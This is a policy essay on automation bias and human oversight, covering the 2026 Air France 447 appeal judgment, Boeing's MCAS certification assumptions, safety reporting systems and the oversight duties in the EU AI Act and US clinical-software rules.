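Under French law, ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company that indirectly caused a death, but an individual who did so must have committed a more serious fault. In either case, the link to the death must be certain. *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) lists six faults and describes each as having contributed indirectly but certainly to the crash.

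| Company | What it did wrong | What the court thought this prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The fault display gave no general message about the origin of the failure | The crew reacting properly in the first seconds |
| Airbus | It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure | The crew recovering the aircraft, still possible at 35,000 feet according to experts |
| Airbus | It rated the probe failure "major" instead of "hazardous" | The European regulator ordering new procedures and training, and a grounding of the aircraft |
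| Airbus | It was slow to inform airlines about the icing incidents | Airlines choosing suitable training in time |
| Air France | Its training was missing or unsuitable for the situation | The crew knowing how to respond |
| Air France | It mishandled safety reports from crews who had met icing in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots getting information they needed |

The judges considered information and training together. According to Boursorama's report on the judgment, they thought the pilots saw several systems apparently degrading but did not understand why, because nobody had told them enough about high-altitude ice crystals and their effects. Airbus knew of 20 high-altitude icing incidents by the day of the crash. The court wrote that listening to pilots' reports was "essential".

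The two courts differed mainly over causation. The appeal judges held that a fault that contributed to a death could support a conviction even if it was not the only cause, and that the acquittal had wrongly separated the pilots' actions from the events that led to them. It is hard to know whether better training would have changed what this pilot did. He had heard a stall warning for nearly a minute, and a course on pitot icing might not have helped him recognise it. But a pilot who knew at once that only the speed readings had failed would have had much less reason to pull up.

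The survival of crews in earlier incidents does not settle this. If each icing incident had a one in ten chance of ending in a crash, 20 incidents in a row would still end safely about 12% of the time. Those 20 flights are reasonable evidence that many crews could cope with the failure, but very weak evidence that it was not hazardous.

The court also went further than a conviction required. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, and the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". The court did not rule out that the pilots had made errors, but it thought they had been too poorly prepared for an "extremely complex failure". That may excuse them, but their actions were still among the causes of the crash.

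Airbus had blamed the crew's erratic actions, and its lawyer said the decision had nothing to do with justice, law or safety. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions. Air France pointed out that judges had twice ruled out its criminal liability. Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence. The convictions are not final while those appeals are pending. According to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a lawyer for the families said a third full trial was possible if the court finds fault with the verdict.

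The Paris criminal court, which had acquitted Airbus and Air France, has since convicted another airline over its training. On 28 September 2026, the court gave the Spanish company Swiftair the same maximum fine over a crash in Mali that killed 116 people, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Algérie360's *Crash du vol Air Algérie au Mali* (2026) reports that the crew left the engines' anti-icing off and ice blocked sensors, which sent false readings to the automatic throttle. The throttle reduced thrust, the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude, and the crew did not react properly before the aircraft stalled. Swiftair had not trained either pilot in stall recovery and had scheduled the session for four months later.

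Swiftair maintains that its training met the standards in force. Sahel Intelligence's *Crash d'Air Algérie* reports that a Spanish court dismissed a case over the crash in 2016, and that Swiftair has not said whether it will appeal the French judgment. If that judgment stands, an airline in France cannot assume that following the regulator's minimum syllabus will protect it from liability.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

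The dispute over whether pitot icing was "major" or "hazardous" concerns a basic step in certification. Manufacturers rate each possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the more severe the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. A major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. If a manufacturer assumes that pilots will quickly deal with a failure, it can justify a milder rating, and a change from hazardous to major allows the failure to happen a hundred times as often.

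Boeing relied on such an assumption for the 737 MAX. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It read only one sensor at a time and could push the nose down again after the pilot corrected it. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

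Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and start correcting it within about four seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose movement without simulating the sensor failure behind it. On the real flights, that failure also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. A 2020 US House committee investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval.

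Between the two crashes, Boeing and the FAA warned pilots and reminded them of an existing procedure, but this did not solve the problem. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS used. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act protects manufacturers' employees who report safety concerns. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Their safety assessments must consider how one failure affects the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. Those times will be realistic only if manufacturers measure them in ordinary pilots who don't know which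 failure is coming. Tests of medical software are unrealistic in the same way if the developer assumes that doctors will catch errors but tests only doctors who have been told to look for them.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. Air France 447 was one of the main cases in her 2019 article, so the French judgment bears directly on her argument.

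Her account fits the defence of the companies, which denied criminal fault and blamed three pilots who had died and could not answer. For 17 years no criminal court convicted anyone. SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) states that the pilots' union had always considered it unacceptable to hold the crew solely responsible. The union is not neutral, but the appeal court agreed with it.

The rest of the evidence is less favourable. The pilots never faced criminal blame, because French law ends a prosecution when the accused dies. They did not bear the cost of compensation either, since the Montreal Convention puts that on the airline. A court also traced the blame to Air France and Airbus, although this took a two-month trial and, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), more than 400 pages.

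"Limited control" is only partly right too. The French aircraft responded to the pilot's commands throughout, but he didn't understand its condition, whereas the Lion Air crew had to counteract a system they didn't know existed. A doctor using a decision tool is usually in a position closer to the French pilots', because she can always reject the advice but may lack the information or time to know when she should.

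A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 is a better example of the legal side of Elish's claim. A self-driving Uber test car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* recounts that Uber settled with the family and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Htin attributes her distraction to the way attention fades during passive monitoring. Attention does fade, but she also chose to watch a show, and the NTSB blamed both her distraction and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers. Elish's claim is a good reason to look beyond the nearest human, but a court can't use it to determine how much blame that person should keep.

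Htin argues that if a regulator requires people to do something they can't do reliably, they will eventually break the rule. His example is social workers who use risk scores. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child dies, and for the bias if they follow a biased score.

### How protected reporting works

Reporting systems are meant to reveal failures before someone dies, whereas courts usually examine them afterwards. The US system was created in response to a crash in December 1974, when a TWA jet descended too early towards Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

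The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened and gives a name so that analysts can call with questions. NASA removes the identifying details, sends the reporter a dated receipt and adds the anonymous account to its database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA also alerts the FAA or others. The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who filed it.

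The FAA may still learn of a reported mistake from radar or a colleague. The person who reported it can then show the receipt as proof of filing. The FAA can record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the act was inadvertent and the person filed the report within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and it excludes anyone with a violation in the previous five years.

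EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires many events to be reported. It also establishes in law the principle of just culture, under which people are punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations but not for honest mistakes.

| | US Aviation Safety Reporting System | EU Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed events and may report any other hazard |
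| Who receives it | NASA | Usually the employer, which passes listed events to the national authority |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 72 hours |
| What it protects | The reporter, from FAA use of the report and from most penalties for inadvertent violations | Reporters and others named, from punishment by the employer because of the report, and generally from state action over inadvertent violations known only through it |
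| What it excludes | Accidents, crimes, deliberate acts, incompetence, recent violations | Wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk; national criminal law still applies |
| What must follow | NASA can issue an alert but cannot order changes | If the analysis finds a safety risk, the organisation reports first results within 30 days and final ones normally within three months |

Unlike the American system, the European one makes somebody responsible for acting on the report. However, the report often goes first to the reporter's employer, which may itself have caused the problem. Each organisation must therefore write internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives, and staff can complain to a separate body if the employer breaks these rules.

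### Whether reports change anything

Protecting people who report errors leads to more reports. Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free of punishment in 2001. According to an account by Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic service, controllers filed about 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 in the year before the change. The number of incidents had not risen 65-fold, so nearly all such events must previously have gone unreported.

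It is hard to show that reports prevent accidents. People choose what to report, so a rise in reports can mean more danger or more willingness to report, and airlines changed their aircraft and training over the same decades. The best evidence comes from particular hazards. Air France crews reported icing before the 2009 crash, but the appeal court found that the airline had not turned their reports into useful information for other pilots. According to Algérie360, another Swiftair crew lost speed in cruise in June 2014, six weeks before the Mali crash, and recovered by turning on the anti-icing and descending. US pilots complained about the 737 MAX and its manual through NASA's reporting system between the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes. None of those reports led to changes that prevented the later accident.

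A regulator should therefore count how many reports led to a change, and how long each change took, as well as how many arrived.

### What medicine has for AI errors

Medicine has parts of the same system. In the US, a 2005 law lets clinicians report errors to patient safety organisations and keeps those reports out of most malpractice suits. It does not protect the medical record itself, and it has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver of penalties. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigates without assigning blame and can normally withhold what witnesses tell it. In 2000, NASA built a reporting system for US veterans' hospitals, modelled on the one for aviation.

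None of these was designed for AI. Software that counts as a medical device falls under the US Food and Drug Administration's reporting rules, which require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Hospitals don't have to report a wrong output that a doctor caught in time, the closest equivalent of an aviation near-miss. Many general chatbots are not regulated as devices. Htin notes that AI failures can also stay hidden in a deployer's internal logs or behind confidentiality agreements. He proposes compulsory reporting of major failures, perhaps including near-misses, to a central database.

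Doctors also have less to report than pilots, because they may not learn of a mistake for years, whereas a flight recorder registers a pilot's mistakes even when she doesn't notice them. A reporting system for decision tools would therefore need to include what hospitals find when they review cases where the doctor agreed with the tool, as well as cases where the doctor overrode it. Each report should also include the software version and the tool's output, which a developer needs to reproduce the error, and record whether the doctor had formed an opinion before seeing the output.

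### Whether trials discourage reporting

Opponents of criminal trials for mistakes argue that people stop reporting when their reports can lead to a trial. There is limited evidence for this. After a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. Ruitenberg, a controller who wrote about the case in 2002, said that incident reports then fell by half. This figure covers only one organisation before and after one event, with no comparison group.

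A similar case in medicine involved an automated drug cabinet. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, used the cabinet's override function and took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake straight away, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Vaught had missed several warnings, so she was not simply the nearest person to blame for a machine's error, but nurses' organisations warned that colleagues would now hide their own mistakes. In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal prosecution for errors, except for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct.

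The Air France judgment, by contrast, gives pilots no new reason to keep quiet, because the court convicted companies and cleared the pilots. The SNPL hopes the verdict will strengthen transparency and the sharing of experience. For managers, however, every report in the company's files is potential evidence that the company knew about a hazard, so a cynical airline might prefer to receive fewer. That would be a large risk, because an airline can't fix problems it doesn't hear about. In Europe, staff have to report the listed events anyway.

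A legislature can reduce the danger by keeping reports out of criminal and disciplinary cases against the people who filed them, while letting courts examine what the company did after receiving them. EU law does much of this for disciplinary cases but leaves criminal cases to the member states. Hospitals would need the same distinction before asking doctors to report that they had followed wrong advice from software. At present, a doctor who makes such a report may be admitting negligence, while the developer may never learn of the error.

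## Placing duties on employers and developers

A doctor who reports that she followed a tool's wrong advice may help get the tool fixed, but she can't redesign its screen or shorten her list of patients. Similarly, she can follow a rule to check the tool's output carefully only if she has time, knows where the tool tends to fail, and has the authority to overrule it.

If a radiologist receives 100 results a day from a tool and a proper check takes three minutes, she needs five hours to check them all. If her rota leaves two hours for checking, she can check at most 40. If she picks those at random, she will look at about 40% of the tool's errors, however conscientious she is. A duty to check all 100 won't change that, but it may lead her to sign off the other 60 without checking them.

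Knowing where the tool tends to make errors would help her use the two hours better. If half of the errors occur in one kind of scan that makes up 20 of the 100 results, she can check those 20 first and then 20 of the others. That would cover about 62% of the errors in the same time. She is unlikely to discover the pattern from her own cases, but the hospital and the developer can find it in their records.

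Spotting an error doesn't help if the person who spots it lacks the authority to be heard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Many of them had insisted that the software was wrong, but the Post Office trusted it over them, so awareness training for sub-postmasters would not have solved the problem.

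| Party | What it controls | What it can't change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Her own judgement, which cases she checks first, whether she reports errors | Her caseload, the display, the tool's error rate |
| Deployer | Choice of tool, staffing, time per case, training, who may overrule the tool, local records | The model, and error data that the developer keeps to itself |
| Developer | Error rate, display, warnings, instructions, updates | Caseloads, and how managers treat staff who disagree with the tool |

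### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI and tools for purposes such as asylum decisions, education and access to public services.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers can build safeguards into the software or specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses.

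Article 14 requires a second person in one case, remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database, usually from a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation is important because the two-person crews in Skitka's experiment did no better than individuals. But EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it treats a second check as disproportionate, even though a false match can do great harm in those settings.

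Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* requires deployers, such as employers, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include time, but the article doesn't say so, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could therefore appoint a well-trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the software, but schedule 40 seconds per scan. Whether that breaches Article 26 would depend on how a court interprets "support".

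Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, including a general chatbot that a lawyer uses for research. It originally required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

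The European Union says it made the change because strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. That reasoning is fair for a small firm that uses AI to draft letters, but the new wording applies equally to a large hospital that uses AI to read scans. The hospital could comply by holding a lecture. The 20-hour course in Pakistan would easily meet the requirement, even though physicians still followed a good deal of wrong advice after taking it.

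### When the duties apply

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed both, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | In force since 2 February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as education and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
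| Articles 14 and 26, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

As of October 2026, literacy is therefore the only one of the three duties that anyone has to meet. The rule in the last row of the table could matter for much longer. If a developer lawfully sells one copy of a scan-reading tool in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Hospitals that use the tool are also exempt. The rule gives developers a reason to put off significant redesigns, including ones that would make errors easier to catch.

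The Commission can also limit Article 14 for medical devices and some other products if existing product law protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply. It can't limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital's duties would remain. The AI Act's requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

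Duties are harder to assign for general chatbots. If a doctor uses one for diagnosis but its developer never intended it as a medical device, Articles 14 and 26 probably don't apply. A hospital that turns the chatbot into a diagnostic tool may itself legally become the provider. The original developer must then tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement, like the licence agreement in the *Sampson* case, can shift much of the burden from the developer to the people using its software.

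### A bias that is hard to prove

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They have two main criticisms of the Act. First, it places the explicit duty to enable awareness on the developer, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. Second, awareness is a state of mind, which is difficult to enforce.

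They see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty as mere notification and add a paragraph about automation bias to the instructions. That would probably achieve little, since Skitka's "Verify" label had no effect. Tesla's Autopilot is a more recent example. US safety regulators found that its design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, and that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and checks. According to Kahn and colleagues, the update came with an optional text summary but no training, and drivers could ignore some of the new safety features. Regulators opened another investigation four months later.

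A developer could also comply by making users too suspicious of the system. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so developers have a reason to encourage people to overrule the system. The deployer and the people affected by its decisions would bear the consequences of the extra mistakes.

Automation bias is difficult to prove. In the earlier hospital example, staff follow the tool's advice in 60% of the cases where it is wrong, and would have made the same mistake unaided in 20% of those cases. If a doctor repeats one of the tool's errors, there is therefore about a one in three chance that she would have made it anyway, and the patient's file would not show whether she would have. For this reason, Laux and Ruschemeier think a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, and that re-enacting the work as an experiment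 would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The developer's standard treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the overseer should object under that standard, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The overseer must also apply discrimination law, which involves more than the developer's threshold. If she accepts the list, it is hard to say whether she deferred to the tool or reasonably disagreed with the developer's test.

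A good reply to the argument about proof is that a regulator doesn't have to prove bias in an individual case. Across 50 wrong outputs, the hospital's staff would make about 30 errors where unaided staff would make 10, a gap far too wide to be chance. Time stamps can also help. If a proper check takes three minutes and most approvals arrive within five seconds, an inspector can conclude without psychological evidence that staff aren't properly checking most outputs. A patient who wants compensation for one decision still has the problem of proof, but she can rely on negligence or product liability instead.

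The reply about workplaces is weaker. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address the causes of automation bias that they control. This is plausible, since training and support that ignore the bias could hardly be sufficient. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. In addition, the Act allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection when employers use AI, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. A union could perhaps use this clause to negotiate a minimum time per case. But all of this depends on what courts, officials and unions choose to do, and the Act itself sets no limit on caseload.

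Data protection law may apply to some of the workplaces where human oversight is weakest. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it when they approve or refuse loans. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still legally be making automated decisions. Under *SCHUFA*, the test is how much the score influences the outcome, so adding a nominal human reviewer is not enough to avoid Article 22.

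Developers can still avoid the high-risk label for a tool on the high-risk list if they decide that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports an assessment that a person has already made. No authority has to approve that judgement beforehand. Automation bias is a reason to doubt such judgements, since a tool meant only to support a decision can end up determining it. The Omnibus kept this exception and reduced what developers must enter about such tools in the public register, though authorities can still ask to see the developer's reasoning.

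### US rules for clinical tools

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14. Several narrower rules apply to medicine, and most of them assume that a clinician who can review a recommendation will do so.

This assumption determines which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's records, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. A tool that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it remains a device.

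In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly, partly because of automation bias. It thought people were more likely to defer to software that gave a single answer or supported an urgent decision, so it treated such software as a device. Under revised guidance from January 2026, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. This lets more tools reach clinicians without FDA review. The exemption relies on clinicians being able to check the recommendations, but nobody has to show that they do.

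Hospitals have their own duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care. A 2024 rule requires organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision support tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule covers simple scoring charts as well as AI, and organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025. Because the rule concerns unequal treatment, a hospital would not breach it if its staff accepted every wrong answer from a tool that failed all groups equally.

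A federal transparency rule did more to inform the people who use the tools. From January 2025, developers of certified health-record systems had to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its purpose, training data, known limits and test results. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the requirement as part of a broader deregulation. A hospital that wants this information would be wise to require it in the purchase contract in case the rule is abolished.

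States have added requirements for human review. Texas lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis and treatment if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. In Illinois, a licensed therapist must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan. California bars health insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary based on AI alone. A physician or another qualified professional must make the decision and consider the patient's own circumstances.

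None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review. ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, physicians signed every refusal without meaningfully reviewing the claims. An inspector could object to this under California's rule about the patient's circumstances, but not under a law that requires only a physician's signature.

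### Whether explanations help

Both the AI Act and the US exemption rely on the idea that people catch more errors when they can see why a tool reached its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians. Each clinician reviewed written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

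The clinicians first worked without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model in some cases and from a deliberately biased model in others. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured overlay on the X-ray that showed which areas had influenced the model.

| Model | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
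|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have exposed the biased models, because their overlays highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease. They made a difference of only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study can't exclude a modest benefit, but fully protecting clinicians would have recovered about 11 points, well outside that range. Two thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased. Those who knew might have interpreted the overlays better, but the study did not test that.

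The format of an explanation may affect how well it works. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. To explain the advice, they showed some physicians a box around the suspicious area and others similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the box and 85.3% with the similar images. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with the box and 26.1% with the similar images.

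Neither format protected physicians from wrong advice, but the box gave better results overall because it led people to accept more of the correct advice. Based on these figures, it would be the better choice unless the tool was wrong about three quarters of the time. A hospital could reasonably buy the version with the box, but the developer shouldn't be allowed to present it as a safeguard against automation bias.

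Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They report that explanations helped when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much quicker to verify. This fits the earlier calculation of when a check is worth a clinician's time and effort. People can check a highlighted maze route by seeing whether it hits a wall, but a doctor shown a coloured patch on an X-ray still has to do nearly all the work of checking the AI's answer.

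Requiring developers to "provide an explanation" is too weak. A better duty would require them to test the tool's display on typical users and publish how often those users follow wrong advice and reject right advice, with and without the explanation.

### Proving that oversight works first

Green (2022) makes a more radical criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require that the official's involvement be meaningful. Green argues from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They fail to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often overrule correct advice.

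The second step in Green's argument is political. When a policy gives an official the last word, an agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm can point to her, which makes it harder for critics to object. The policy makes a flawed tool acceptable without making it safer. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for a system that her superiors chose. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes the same shift of blame, but Green argues that the law can create it in advance.

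Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review the justification and could reject it. An agency could not cite staff oversight as a reason for adopting an algorithm unless it could show that its staff catch the algorithm's errors.

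The most serious objection is that waiting can do harm. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than radiologists working in the usual way. A service that screens 100,000 women a year and waits a year to gather its own evidence would find about 140 fewer cancers. It would find some of them later, and some would never have caused harm. Poor oversight isn't always a reason to reject a tool either. Skitka's students were bad at correcting their aid's mistakes but still did better with it than without it.

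That objection holds only for tools supported by evidence. MASAI shows that researchers can test a tool and its users together before general use, and a service that adopts the same tool in the same way could often rely on that result. Green's demand is harder to meet for a tool with no such trial, as it should be. An agency could still start quickly by introducing the tool in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing their results with the other half's.

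A second difficulty is that the proof may not stay valid once the tool is in use, because people behave differently in tests, the tool changes, and staff may become less attentive once errors are rare. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem. A one-off approval would therefore not be enough, and tests would need to be repeated. As with training courses, a national body could do this for agencies too small to afford it.

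Public review is the least convincing part of the proposal. Voters or their representatives can properly decide whether a government should score families for the risk of child abuse, but they have no special ability to judge whether a social worker will notice a wrong score. They may also approve a popular tool on poor evidence. It would be better to leave the testing of oversight to people who know how to do it.

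### What two armed services did with similar weapons

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS work in very similar ways, which makes them useful for comparing employers. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can classify them as friendly or hostile. Both can either fire automatically unless somebody intervenes or leave the decision to a person. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services organised the people around these systems.

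| | Army (Patriot) | Navy (AEGIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favoured decisions by people |
| Who identifies a target | Operators often accepted the system's classification | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in automatic mode |
| Training | Reviewers criticised "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty |

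In 2003 Patriot crews were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three aircrew. In some of these incidents the system was not in fully automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented those attacks. The operators had learned to react fast and trust the system, encouraged by its success in the 1991 Gulf War.

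The Navy's approach didn't prevent disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. If a hospital simply taught its staff to distrust software, doctors under pressure could make the same kind of error and reject a correct result.

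The comparison is good evidence that employers can use the same kind of tool in very different ways, but poor evidence about which way is safer. There were only a handful of accidents, in different wars, and nobody knows how many correct decisions each service made. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes accident, so it isn't evidence of how that crew was trained. The Navy taught its crews that the equipment could fail, but the manual still told them to treat an aircraft as hostile if they were short of time and couldn't get a proper identification signal.

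Developers must also decide how far a tool should restrict its user, and the evidence doesn't favour one answer. Airbus builds limits into its aircraft so that, in normal operation, a pilot can't push them beyond what the structure can bear. Boeing warns pilots but lets them override the limits. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches safe if the manufacturer applies them consistently and tells pilots about changes, which Boeing failed to do with its MCAS flight-control software. A rule for developers should therefore require realistic tests and clear notice of changes, but leave the degree of automation open.

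### Rewriting a vague duty

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. An inspector can confirm that a hospital has appointed somebody and kept a training certificate, but can't easily tell whether the oversight works. For hospitals that use software to read scans, a regulator could replace each of the three quoted terms with a specific requirement that an inspector can check.

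| Word in Article 26 | Duty | How the inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Everyone who decides with the tool has passed a test within the past year, on the current version, with both right and wrong outputs | Compares test results with the rota |
| Training | Each person has practised with at least one failure of every function of the tool | Examines the exercises and the attendance list |
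| Authority | Staff can reject an output without permission, in no more steps than it takes to accept one | Tries it on the software and interviews staff in private |
| Support | The rota allows enough time for a full check of every result that staff must check | Times some checks and compares them with the rota and the time stamps |

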